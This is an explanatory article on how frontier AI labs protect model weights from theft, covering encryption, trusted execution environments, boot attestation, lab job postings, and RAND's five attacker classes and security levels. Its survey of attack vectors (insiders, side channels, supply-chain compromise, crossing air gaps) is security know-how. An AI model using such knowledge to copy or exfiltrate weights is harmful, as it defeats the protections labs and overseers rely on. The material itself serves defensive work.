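# Trusted computing and cryptography jobs at frontier AI labs, and how they protect model weights

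## What are model weights, and what do trusted computing and cryptography do for them?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable models, have reason to guard their weights more closely than almost anything else they own, and they hire specialists in cryptography and trusted computing to do it. Cryptography is the mathematics of keeping data secret and detecting changes to it. Trusted computing uses hardware to check and prove what software a machine is running. Specialists in both fields aim to prevent exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of a system. Cryptography makes a stolen file useless without its key, and trusted computing helps the lab decide which machines and programs may have that key.

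### What a thief would get

A language model is a neural network, a very long series of multiplications and additions that turns input text into a prediction of what comes next. The layout of those operations is the model's architecture. The weights are the values the operations multiply by, and training adjusts them over an enormous body of text until the predictions improve. *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (OpenAI, 2024) describes weights as sequences of numbers in a file or a series of files.

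The files are big because they hold so many numbers. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the frontier lab Anthropic. At two bytes per weight, a common format, a trillion weights fill two terabytes. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how labs could secure their weights, considers this size an advantage for the defender, because terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice and stop than a short document.

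Producing the weights is expensive. RAND cites estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years and cost $78 million, and that training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. A GPU is the most common kind of accelerator, a chip built for AI calculations. A thief avoids the expense of training, the data collection, and the research behind the training method, and needs only two more things.

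One is computing power for inference, which means running the finished model. In 2024 RAND put the cost of inference at under half a US cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A model of several terabytes will not fit into the memory of one accelerator, so the thief has to own or rent a group of them, but this costs far less than training the model. The other is the architecture, which is hard to protect. Many researchers and engineers have to know it to do their work, and it is a small enough piece of information that any of them could memorize it. A thief might also be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

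A company that serves a model from its own machines can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but these controls don't bind someone running a copy of the weights elsewhere. The company also can't recall the copy, or disable stolen weights the way it can disable a stolen password by replacing it within minutes.

### A secret that cannot stay offline

The best protection organisations have found for very valuable digital secrets is to keep them offline. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, each depend on a root key that underpins every certificate they issue. OpenAI points out that because an authority needs this key only occasionally, it can keep the key permanently off the Internet in guarded, special-purpose hardware, and can split it into shares so that several people must come together to rebuild it. Owners of cryptocurrency similarly use "cold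 wallets", which hold the keys to their money on devices with no network connection.

Almost all the usefulness of model weights comes from using them online, so the machines that hold them must accept requests from millions of strangers. Researchers also need the weights on the clusters where they train and modify models, which makes every credential for those clusters worth stealing. In OpenAI's view, this need for availability separates weights from other high-value software assets.

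Some cryptographic keys do have to be online, such as the key with which a web server proves its identity. Such a key is usually protected by keeping it inside a chip. The server sends the chip a message and the chip sends back a signature, so the key never leaves. This works because the key is tiny and the chip performs only a few fixed operations. Inference, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain, needs full access to the weights, the input and the output. The arithmetic also involves billions of numbers for each token, and no key-guarding chip has the memory or speed to do it.

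People who send questions to a model don't need to read its weight files, and RAND observes that most uses inside a lab don't require unrestricted access to the full weights either. If the computation could happen inside a sealed compartment with a narrow opening for inputs and outputs, the weights could be online without being exposed. Much of the engineering described below is an attempt to build such a compartment at the scale of a data centre.

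### Data at rest, in transit and in use

Security engineers distinguish three states of data. A weight file stored on a disk is at rest. While the file is being sent over a network to a server, it is in transit. Once the server has loaded it into memory and is calculating with it, it is in use.

Encryption handles the first two well. An encryption key is a string of secret bits that controls how encryption scrambles data, and anyone with the key can recover the original. In the simplest arrangement, the same key encrypts and decrypts. In public-key cryptography, keys come in pairs, and only the holder of the private key can decrypt what a sender encrypts with the public key. A thief who takes an encrypted disk or taps an encrypted line gets nothing of value without the decryption key.

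However, ordinary processors can't do useful arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so the server decrypts the weights before using them. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider them too immature for inference at this scale. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft report from the US standards institute NIST, describes the normal practice in the cloud, where providers encrypt data at rest and in transit but not during processing. While the weights are decrypted in memory, anyone who controls the operating system can read them, including an attacker who has broken in or an authorized administrator.

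Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by an industry body called the Confidential Computing Consortium, gives the standard definition: protecting data in use by performing the computation in a hardware-based, attested trusted execution environment. A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a hardware-isolated area whose memory even the machine's operating system and administrators cannot read. In a typical design, the processor encrypts data before writing it to memory and decrypts it only when the computation needs it. Some TEEs enclose part of a single application, and others enclose a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running on a real one. The consortium requires a TEE to provide some assurance that outsiders cannot see the data inside it, alter that data or alter the code. Outsiders here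 means other programs, the host's operating system, the system administrators, the company that owns the building and anyone else with physical access to the hardware.

"Cannot" needs qualifying, because the Confidential Computing Consortium, which wrote the definition, aims only to make attacks economically or logically unviable. It disclaims absolute security and adds that nation states may weigh the costs differently. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, similarly concludes that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications but adds a significant layer of defence.

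### From power-on to a signed attestation

A TEE is of little use to a lab that cannot tell a real one from a fake. A compromised server can falsely report that it is sound, and software running on it cannot independently verify that report. Verification has to begin below the software, and it relies on two more cryptographic tools.

A hash is a short number computed from a file of any length. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash, and for the hash functions now in use, nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A hash can therefore identify a piece of software, and engineers call it the software's measurement. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce for a given message and that anyone with the matching public key can check. When the message is a piece of software or its hash, the signature shows who vouches for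 the software.

*Hardware-Enabled Security*, a NIST report by Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues (2022), describes how a server with an Intel processor checks its firmware, the low-level code that starts the hardware. Before the server leaves the factory, its manufacturer permanently burns a public key into the silicon. This key is part of the server's root of trust, the hardware component, with its secret key, that all later checks of the machine depend on. When the server is switched on, the processor first authenticates a small signed module. That module loads the first block of the firmware and checks the block's signature against the burned-in key. If the signature is wrong, the server shuts down.

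If the opening block is correct, it verifies the rest of the firmware. The firmware then checks the program that loads the operating system against a database of permitted and forbidden signatures, and that program verifies the operating system. In this procedure, called secure boot, each stage verifies the next before running it and refuses to run anything that fails.

A second procedure, measured boot, goes on alongside. Here each stage hashes the next before handing over control and sends the hash to a trusted platform module, or TPM, a separate chip that generates keys and guards small secrets. The TPM keeps the hashes in special registers, and software cannot simply write a value of its choice into one. It can only ask the chip to "extend" the register, which works like this:

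new value = hash(old value followed by new measurement)

The final value therefore depends on every measurement and their order. Malicious code that the server loads during the boot can add entries, but it cannot remove the entry that records it, and it has no practical way to make the register match that of a clean machine.

The two procedures answer different needs. Secure boot makes a decision on the spot. Measured boot, as *Introduction to the Secure Boot Chain* puts the contrast, verifies nothing and only records, so that someone can judge the record later. That someone may be stricter than the server. An old version of the firmware with a known flaw may still carry a valid signature and pass secure boot, while a lab that inspects the measurements can see the version and turn the machine away. (The vocabulary is unsettled. In that guide "trusted boot" is another name for measured boot;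 in *What measured boot and trusted boot means for Linux* it is a separate process.)

The TPM can now sign its registers with a key that never leaves the chip. This produces an attestation, a statement signed by hardware that identifies the code running in a machine or TEE. The lab then knows what code the server started with, but the weights are still unprotected in memory, because a TPM protects keys and not the data of running programs. To protect the weights there, the server has to start a TEE.

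Suppose a lab starts a virtual machine inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The hardware measures the initial contents, which can include firmware, the loader, the operating system and the application (Bartock et al., 2026). The program inside generates a new key pair, keeps the private key, and puts the public key in a report with the measurements. The TEE signs the report with its attestation key, which is rooted in the hardware and vouched for by the processor's manufacturer. A remote verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with the values it expects for the approved software. If both checks pass, the lab can use the public key to send a secret that only this TEE can open, such as the key to the weights.

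Real systems combine the two kinds of attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a TEE whose attestation document includes TPM register values, and NIST's 2026 prototype reaches the TEE on Microsoft's cloud through a device that appears as a TPM. Both kinds work the same way. The system measures software before running it and signs the measurement with a key the software cannot access, and another party compares the measurement with the expected value.

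That logic has limits that careful engineering of the boot chain cannot remove. A measurement identifies code but does not show that the code is any good. Bartock and colleagues define a *trusted* element as one that others rely on, and a *trustworthy* element as one that deserves that reliance. An approved program with a bug still produces the expected hash, and a measurement taken at start-up will not change if an attacker exploits the bug an hour later. Someone also has to check the result. A lab that switched on memory encryption but never checked an attestation would be trusting the server without verifying it. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) warns against treating confidential computing as a single control, since its benefit grows with how deeply an organisation builds it into servers, networks and applications.

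### Who distrusts whom

Whoever runs a conventional server can read what is on it. Confidential inference, which means running a trained model inside TEEs, is meant for situations where others don't want the operator to have that access. Pattern Labs and Anthropic name three parties. The model owner wants to hide the weights and architecture from the other two. The user wants to hide the questions and answers. The service provider, usually a cloud company or data centre operator, wants to sell the use of its machines while assuring both customers that it cannot see their secrets.

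A model owner worries that people at the provider could get access to its weights. OpenAI asks that unauthorised cloud engineers and data-centre technicians have no access to weights, and that adversaries can't get access by recruiting those employees or abusing their credentials. The owner may also worry about insiders, meaning employees, contractors or suppliers who misuse their legitimate access or are forced to. For models with dangerous capabilities, which call for the upper levels of RAND's five-level security scale, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner may want to seal the weights from the start of training, so that its own staff never have direct access.

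These wishes partly conflict. An attestation gives the user a hash, which is useful only if the user knows which code produces it and what that code does with the data. Ideally the user would inspect the code, but the lab may not want to publish code that reveals its architecture. Unless one of them yields or both accept an outside auditor, the user still has to trust the lab, even if they no longer have to trust the cloud company.

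All three parties also rely on the hardware manufacturer. The Confidential Computing Consortium says an advantage of hardware protection is that it removes the need to trust the makers of operating systems and device drivers, and the provider's administrators. It is still necessary to trust the chip company and whoever handles the signing keys. Anyone who obtained the private key behind a root of trust could sign an attestation for a machine with no protection, and the verifier could not tell from the signature that the attestation was false.

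## What do the people in these jobs do, and why do labs hire them?

Labs need people to build the boot checks, decide which measurements to accept and look after the keys. At OpenAI, much of this work falls to the Trusted Computing and Cryptography team, part of the company's security organisation. Most of what outsiders can learn about the team comes from its job postings. These are good evidence of what the company wanted to hire for on a given date, but they don't reliably show what it has built or whether it filled the jobs.

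### OpenAI's Trusted Computing and Cryptography team

The fullest description of the team is in OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Trusted Computing and Cryptography* (2025), an August job posting that survives as a copy on a job board. OpenAI divides the team's work into cryptography, key management and trusted hardware.

The cryptography has to be fast and work at scale. A method that is quick enough for a password file may be too slow for model weights. A program that decrypts one gigabyte per second needs more than half an hour to decrypt the two terabytes of a trillion-weight model, and the servers can't handle requests until it finishes. OpenAI asks the people in these jobs to write performance-critical code in Rust and Python, and basic cryptographic libraries that its other engineers can build on.

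OpenAI's description of key management includes "secure offline physical backups" and multi-party computation, which lets several machines use a key jointly without any of them holding all of it. Once a lab encrypts a file, it must avoid losing the key or letting a thief copy it. Offline backups protect against loss, and multi-party computation makes theft harder because breaking into one machine isn't enough to get the key. OpenAI does not specify which keys it protects in these ways.

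The hardware work includes boot measurements, enclaves (another name for TEEs) and confidential computing on GPUs. OpenAI's examples of the technology are TPMs, secure boot, Intel SGX (which encloses part of an application), AMD SEV (which encloses a whole virtual machine) and Nitro Enclaves (isolated compartments on Amazon's cloud servers). The company also wants engineers to develop remote attestation and "runtime TPM measurement", in which a server keeps measuring programs as it runs, so it is more likely to record an attack that measured boot would miss.

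OpenAI doesn't mention model weights in this posting or in the team's postings for a security researcher, a hardware engineer and an architect. But in its 2024 post on secure infrastructure, the company proposed using the same technologies to protect weights, so it is fairly safe to infer that these jobs are connected to that goal. OpenAI does mention weights in its posting for *Software Engineer, Infrastructure Security*, a job on a neighbouring team that guards the clusters and builds key management systems.

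OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Host Assurance* describes a third team, which decides whether a newly delivered server may run anything. Its engineers compare the hardware and firmware with what the vendor claimed to ship, give each machine a cryptographic identity and watch for later changes. At least two teams therefore work on attestation and at least two on key management, so the team names are only a rough guide to who protects the weights.

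### Four jobs on one team

OpenAI has advertised at least four roles on its Trusted Computing and Cryptography team. The architect's posting is on OpenAI's careers page, while the details of the other three come from copies on job boards.

| Role | Main duties | Background OpenAI wants | Base pay per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Researcher | Find and exploit weaknesses across the AI stack; brief executives and outside partners | Leadership of high-stakes security research; eligibility for a security clearance | $324,000–490,000 |
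| Software Engineer | Write cryptographic libraries; build key management and attestation systems | Large production systems; deployed cryptography; Python, with Rust or C/C++ | $308,000–465,000 |
| Hardware Security Engineer | Design secure chips with vendors; write cryptographic software | At least 10 years in hardware security or hardware–software co-design | $308,000–465,000 |
| Hardware Platform Security Architect | Design the security of chips, boards and complete systems | At least 10 years in the same fields; secure hardware deployed at scale | $293,000–490,000 |

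Of the jobs that involve building systems, the software engineer's is the broadest. OpenAI wants someone who can tell when an off-the-shelf product will do and can quickly write a replacement when it won't. It asks for familiarity with TPMs and enclaves, but it stresses experience running very large systems and managing keys in production.

The two hardware roles overlap a good deal. OpenAI's *Hardware Security Engineer, Trusted Computing and Cryptography*, a posting that had closed by February 2026, would design future hardware with outside vendors and with OpenAI's own kernel, compiler and machine-learning engineers, and would also write cryptographic libraries. OpenAI's *Hardware Platform Security Architect* doesn't write libraries and is more involved in manufacturing, working with OpenAI's own chip designers and with foundries, the plants that manufacture chips. For both roles OpenAI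 would like some knowledge of low-precision computing, in which chips save time and memory by using shorter numbers. Accelerators usually run large models this way, so a security feature that slowed low-precision computing would be hard to get adopted.

OpenAI's *Security Researcher, Trusted Computing and Cryptography* listing, by contrast, describes attack research and includes no duty to build cryptography, despite the team's name. OpenAI posted the job on 26 September 2025, according to a dated job-board copy, and had closed it by August 2026.

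The researcher would first produce an "AI Stack Threat Map" of weaknesses at every stage from the training data to the deployed model. OpenAI is particularly concerned with attacks that cross layers. Different teams own the compilers, the software that runs the model and the control systems that manage the machines, and each team may judge a flaw in its own layer to be minor. An attacker who chains several minor flaws may still reach something valuable. The researcher would therefore collect information from all the teams, look for such chains and try to exploit them.

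Attacks on language models can be hard to reproduce because the models usually choose each token partly at random. An attack that works once may fail on the next attempt with identical input. OpenAI asks for seeded runs, which repeat the same random choices, and for tight control of the test software, so that another person can reproduce a vulnerability before the company acts on it.

The researcher would also be OpenAI's main technical contact for certain outside partners, "including potential U.S. government stakeholders". Candidates didn't need a security clearance but had to be eligible for one, and OpenAI favoured people who had led research for national-security or critical-infrastructure sponsors. One stated goal was to better target security research spending across defence and the public sector. These details suggest that people outside the company would read the researcher's reports,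 although OpenAI doesn't name any agency or confirm that one became a partner.

The pay ranges cover base salary, with equity on top, and are wide partly because pay varies by location. For the researcher job, OpenAI offered at least $405,000 in San Francisco, Seattle or New York and at least $324,000 in its lowest-paid US zone, with the same maximum everywhere. Pay also seems to have risen. According to a job site's summary from February 2025, OpenAI offered the software engineer $279,000 to $385,000, and the top of the range was about a fifth higher six months later. However, the summary is secondhand, and the two listings may not have been for the same seniority.

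### OpenAI's stated reasons

OpenAI explained its reasons in its May 2024 post on secure infrastructure. It believes network monitoring and access controls can provide a strong defence, but not the maximum protection for weights that have to stay online. It proposed six additional measures.

The first is trusted computing for accelerators, and it is the one closest to the team's work. OpenAI wanted GPUs to have three properties:

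1. A GPU can prove cryptographically that it is genuine and that nobody has tampered with it. The lab can then refuse to send weights to a counterfeit or altered device.
2. The weights remain encrypted until they are loaded on the GPU. An attacker who breaks into the storage system or the server's main processor finds only encrypted files.
3. Each GPU has its own cryptographic identity, so the lab can encrypt weights for particular GPUs or groups of them. A thief who copies the file can't decrypt it on other GPUs, even ones of the same model. Users could also encrypt their questions all the way to the GPU that answers them.

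The other measures deal with attacks that a secure GPU would not stop. OpenAI wanted sensitive systems to be able to work without an Internet connection, and wanted cloud companies to guarantee that one customer could not reach another's weights. For data centres, it proposed guards, rules requiring two people for sensitive actions, and bans on carrying storage devices in or out. It also suggested research into remote "kill switches" that could isolate a building or wipe its data. It called for security audits designed for AI and for the use of AI in cyber defence, noting that it already used its own models to read security logs too large for human analysts. Last, it asked for overlapping controls, because it assumed that individual ones would fail, and for research into how to get around all the measures it proposed. The security researcher job it advertised sixteen months later involves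 similar research.

OpenAI wrote that the success of confidential computing for GPUs was "far from given". The technology was just reaching the market, it still lacked the scale and performance that many large models need, and older versions on CPUs had contained vulnerabilities. OpenAI gave this uncertainty as the reason to invest early. By this account, it hired the specialists as much to find out whether the technology could work for frontier models as to install it. The post is also partly a recruitment notice and ends by inviting readers to join the company.

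Confidential computing also had some support from outside the company. Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND centre behind the 2024 study of weight security, discussed the findings in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*. His team had interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, security companies and national security, and he was surprised that they agreed in favour of confidential computing. He recommended that AI companies prioritise deploying it. He also warned that some people were beginning to treat it as a complete solution, although it does nothing to prevent several of the attacks in the RAND study.

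### A lab that designs its own chip

The GPUs a lab buys come with a root of trust. The vendor designs it, gives each chip a secret key, signs the firmware, and vouches for the chip when a customer checks an attestation. A lab that designs its own accelerator has to do this work itself or find partners to do it.

OpenAI is now in that position. It announced an inference chip called Jalapeño in June, with the first deployment planned by the end of the year (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI designed the architecture. Broadcom, an American chip company, turned it into a manufacturable chip and supplied the networking technology, and the electronics manufacturer Celestica worked on the boards and racks. The announcement covers speed, energy use and cost, but does not mention attestation, memory encryption or any other security feature.

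One example of this work is OpenAI's *Systems Software Engineer, Security, First Party Hardware* job, listed on its careers page with pay of $230,000 to $385,000. The engineer would join the hardware organisation and be responsible for security from a device's early design until its disposal.

Each device gets its identity and keys at the factory, through a process that must keep contract manufacturers from learning the secrets. Engineers test new chips through debug ports that can expose nearly everything inside, so someone must make sure these ports are locked before the device handles real weights. When the device reaches a data centre, the lab has to enrol it, check its attestation and issue its certificates. It then needs firmware updates and protection against rollbacks, in which an attacker reinstalls old but validly signed firmware.

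A failed board may leave the building for repair while its storage still holds keys or other sensitive data, and retired equipment raises the same concern. The engineer's duties at OpenAI include both repair and decommissioning. They also cover the small management computers that let technicians control a server remotely, which give attackers another way in, and the emergency access procedures that staff use when the normal ones fail.

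Designing the chip makes OpenAI less dependent on an outside vendor's security decisions, but OpenAI must still trust Broadcom, Celestica and the foundry, which all handle the design or the hardware. Designing the chip itself may also make it harder for OpenAI to prove to users that it can't read their data. If OpenAI controls its chips' root keys, a user who checks an attestation is relying on the company's claims about its own hardware, unless an outside party verifies how OpenAI made the chips and handled the keys.

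### Comparable jobs at other labs

Anthropic hires for much the same work under different names. Its careers page lists a *Systems Integrity Security Architect*, who designs secure boot and attestation for bare-metal servers, which the lab controls directly, without a cloud provider's software underneath. The architect also sets rules for actions that need several people's approval. Anthropic asks for at least eight years of experience, offers $300,000 to $405,000, and stresses that the controls must not slow down training.

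Anthropic's *Offensive Hardware Security Engineer, Platform Security* (2026), first published in July, pays $320,000 to $405,000 for someone to attack such systems. The engineer audits boot chains and attestation for flaws and must make sure that every flaw is removed from production and doesn't return. Anthropic prefers people who have practised fault injection, which disturbs a chip to cause an error an attacker can use, and side-channel analysis, which infers secrets from physical signs such as power use. The job is narrower and more closely tied to repairs than that of OpenAI's security researcher, who was to cover the whole AI stack and work with outside partners.

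Anthropic's *Engineering Manager, Hardware Platform Security* is responsible for "the integrity of the hosts that hold model weights", according to a job-board copy of the posting. Anthropic links this work to its AI Safety Level commitments, which require stronger safeguards for more capable models.

Anthropic's posting for a *Security Labs Engineer*, with pay of $405,000 to $485,000, is the most informative about what a lab has yet to settle. The engineer runs security experiments of about six months each, some of which Anthropic expects to fail. In one, engineers build a mock research environment under extreme isolation and measure how much the isolation reduces productivity. In another, they try out a system in which even Anthropic's researchers use models only through an interface, without access to the raw weights. In a third, they examine whether confidential computing is feasible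 from training through to deployment, which Anthropic calls "an open question, not a committed roadmap item".

That remark is a reason to read all the other postings cautiously. Without it, an outsider could easily have concluded that Anthropic already used confidential computing to protect its models throughout their life, because the company co-wrote a detailed design for confidential inference with Pattern Labs and seeks engineers with experience of TEEs. Similarly, OpenAI's list of Intel, AMD and Amazon technologies shows which tools the company wants its engineers to know, but not which of them protect the weights.

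A search found no trusted-computing roles at Google DeepMind, but it did not cover Google's own infrastructure teams, where such jobs would probably be. According to an excerpt from the lab's *Security Lead, Agentic Red Team* listing on a job site, the lab leaves conventional infrastructure protection to Google so that its red team can concentrate on attacks specific to AI. The nearest role, also from a job-board copy, is *Research Scientist/Engineer, Model Threat Defense*, which concerns people who try to extract a model's abilities without authorisation. One method is distillation, which means training another model on the first model's outputs and does not require copying the weights.

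The closest matches at SpaceXAI, also known as xAI, are more general jobs. Its *Infrastructure Security Engineer* (2026) covers cloud security for the company's AI systems, social network and payments business, but not attestation or building cryptographic systems. The company asks for three to five years of experience and offers $100,000 to $258,000. Its *Infrastructure Security Engineer, Datacenter* is a closer match because it calls for a focus on GPU and firmware security. A job-board copy lists the pay as $200,000 to $340,000. We have not checked Meta's postings, so we don't know whether it hires for this work.

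### Routes into the work

Nevo described two routes in his 2024 interview with Rodriguez and Harris. On the technical route, people build or test secure systems at the labs, at outside research organisations or in government agencies. On the policy route, they use a thorough knowledge of security to write rules that could work in practice. He called the shortage of people who can do this policy work a key bottleneck for governments, think tanks and the labs.

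He saw an "enormous need" for people who understand both cyber and physical security, especially those willing to prepare for future models instead of doing the security work that companies already do. This is one man's view from two years ago, and RAND was hiring for both kinds of work at the time. The pay offered since then is consistent with a shortage.

People in the technical jobs rarely start their careers at a frontier lab. OpenAI asks for at least ten years of experience for the hardware roles on its Trusted Computing team, and Anthropic asks for seven or eight for most of its comparable jobs. The skills come mainly from other industries, where people work on firmware and chip security, cloud infrastructure, and large cryptographic systems. OpenAI doesn't ask its software engineer for any background in machine learning, and the security researcher is the only one on the team who must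 know how training, inference and accelerators fit together. OpenAI lists an advanced degree as "nice to have" for its hardware roles, and Anthropic requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience.

Someone with less experience might start in a related job that doesn't involve weights but teaches the skills needed to protect them. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Private Computing* needs five years of software engineering experience and uses TEEs to keep users' data private even from OpenAI. Its *Software Engineer, HSM Infrastructure Security, Consumer Devices* needs five years of experience with secure firmware and writes the software that controls what the keys in hardware security modules (HSMs) may sign. HSMs are tamper-resistant devices that store keys and carry out operations with them.

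A website called Anthropic's *Security Teams* describes how the company interviews security engineers, but it is not on Anthropic's domain and its origin is unconfirmed. It lists a coding test, a system design exercise and a discussion of a past project the candidate chooses, then two days of technical and teamwork interviews, followed by reference checks.

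## Who might steal model weights, and what level of defence would stop them?

The protection a lab's weights need depends on who might try to steal them. Measures that stop an amateur will hardly delay an intelligence agency, and the stronger ones that might stop it would also slow down everyone who works at the lab. RAND tried to match defences to attackers in its 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, and later standards and proposals have adopted the report's five security levels.

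The researchers interviewed 32 experts. Of these, 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies, four more had worked at one, and two specialised in insider threats. The study covers only theft, not sabotage of a model or misuse through a legitimate account.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND classifies operations by their "operational capacity" (OC), so the same government can appear in more than one class, depending on how much effort it puts into an operation. Each class includes all the abilities of the classes below it.

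OC1 covers amateurs, as well as more experienced hackers who attack at random. OC2 covers professional hackers making a moderate effort. OC3 includes famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and the lab's own disgruntled employees. OC4 covers the routine operations of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can carry out more than 100 a year. OC5 covers the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending against OC5, compares such an operation to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion, expertise years ahead of anything public, and access that a state has built up over decades.

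RAND put angry employees in the same class as crime syndicates because defending against either one costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap.

The price of a single break-in also understates the gap between a criminal group and a state. An analyst might estimate that a new way to take over Chrome costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already has one can use it against another target for much less, because it spreads the cost of people, tools and access over many operations. RAND therefore warns against judging security by what an attack would cost someone starting from nothing.

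### Thirty-eight attack vectors

RAND lists 38 attack vectors (methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights) in nine categories. It included a method if there was evidence of successful real-world use, if several experts testified to secret uses, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely.

Four of the categories, with 15 vectors, are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it. Some of these methods need little skill. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a fix was released. Others need a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A lab can also weaken its own defences by leaving an extra copy of the weights on a less secure machine.

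Another category contains five attack vectors specific to AI, such as planting malicious code in machine-learning software or sending a model an input that makes its server run the attacker's code. It also includes distillation and other ways of reproducing a model without copying its weight files.

The last four categories contain 18 vectors that go beyond ordinary hacking:

- getting data from networks that are hard to reach, for example by wiretap, through side channels, or by crossing an air gap (the lack of any connection to outside networks)
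- physical access, from a planted USB device to an armed break-in or a military takeover
- compromised suppliers of equipment, code or services
- bribery, extortion, and placing a spy as a job candidate

RAND scored how feasible each attack vector is for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The score is roughly the likelihood that a single operation could carry out the attack, taking into account whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk. If a class is diverse, the score is for its most capable member.

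Eight of the vectors score 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5. A lab could reasonably ignore those eight only if it worries about criminals and its own employees but not about states. For the other 30, syndicates and states differ in degree, though states have a large advantage in some because they can draw on a stock of zero-days instead of finding one for each target.

These scores are for attacks on an average technology company that has only basic security, plus any specific defence the method targets. An attack also counts as successful if it only helps the attacker on the way to the weights. A score of 5 therefore doesn't mean that the attacker will probably get the weights from a well-defended lab. But each score is for one operation, and attackers can try again. If an operation has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds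 is about 65%.

### Five levels of defence

The security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the five attacker classes. RAND first placed each countermeasure in the level matching the weakest attacker class that scored above 1 on the attack method that the countermeasure addresses. It then adjusted the lists after several rounds of comments from the experts. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

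| Level | Attackers | Main measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Multifactor login; access logs; regular software updates; basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort (OC2) | Weights only on servers; all keys in a key management system; monitoring of every copy; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Access only through interfaces that resist copying; approval by several people; an insider threat programme; two independent security layers |
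| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers (OC4) | Confidential computing; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; a ban on devices near the weights; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Completely isolated weight storage; formal verification of key hardware; supervision of everyone with access; eight independent layers |

RAND hedges its claims about every security level. A system at one of the first four levels can "likely" thwart the attackers that level is meant to stop, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations.

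The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for a company that already follows good industry practice. SL2 mainly requires applying familiar security measures everywhere. It isn't designed to stop insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 is designed for attackers who have some unexpected advantage, such as a job at the company, a zero-day, or more time to study the system than its developers had.

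RAND's standard for SL3 follows from this assumption. If defenders can't predict how an attacker will get in, they have to reduce the number of places where getting in would be useful. Under SL3, the lab keeps the weights in a central store on dedicated devices. Fewer people can use them, and they must do so through simple software that makes copying difficult. Several people must approve sensitive actions, and staff and automated systems look for unusual behaviour. The lab gives an elite outside team substantial funding and access to its designs and code to test what an insider could do. Suppliers must meet the same standard as the lab, including the makers of its air conditioners. For general controls, RAND refers labs to NIST's existing standard, SP 800-171.

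At SL4, the lab no longer relies on software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. An attacker who can rewrite the program that limits outgoing data can remove the limit, so a physical device has to enforce it. RAND also calls for confidential computing at this level.

### How much weight the expert scores can bear

The scores are closer to a negotiated opinion than to measurements. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks with no number. RAND showed the experts tentative scores, asked for corrections and held workshops. It describes the results as a conceptual "center of mass" rather than an average, and it overruled claims that contradicted documented attacks.

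The experts largely agreed about the ordinary hacking categories, except on large stocks of zero-days. Their answers varied widely on the 18 vectors involving spies, suppliers, physical access and hard-to-reach networks, especially on side channels. They agreed that nobody knew much about how feasible the AI-specific attacks were. They differed much more over OC4 and OC5 than over the weaker classes of attacker.

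The experts also disagreed more about the stronger defences. They argued little about SL1 and SL2, and their disagreements about SL3 were mostly about details. But some thought SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Because they were so divided, their views can't establish that eight independent layers would stop a state, or that four would be too few.

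More interviews might not solve the problem, because much of the evidence is secret. Many of the national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND therefore thinks its scores for states may be too low. It also assumes that the lab's own government is not the thief, and says a lab would have a much harder job in a country whose intelligence services attack domestic targets.

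The levels are most reliable as a checklist for SL1 to SL3. If a lab lacks several SL3 measures, its defences against criminals and insiders are probably weak, whatever the exact score of each attack vector. Even a lab that has everything on the SL5 list would have only a plausible claim to be safe. RAND offers the lists as a starting point for security teams, not as a formal compliance standard.

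### Known leaks and thefts

RAND knew of one case, or arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The clear case is Meta's language model LLaMA. In early 2023 Meta was giving the weights to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted a copy online for anyone to download. The second is a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed in January 2024 that an employee of an early customer had leaked the weights.

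In both cases, the weights came from people the company or its customer had given access to. Encrypting the files in storage and in transit would not have helped, because the recipients needed usable copies. Meta and Mistral could have kept the weights on their own servers and let others send requests, or in principle sealed the customer's copy in a TEE. We can't learn much from either leak about how well a lab can defend weights it keeps to itself.

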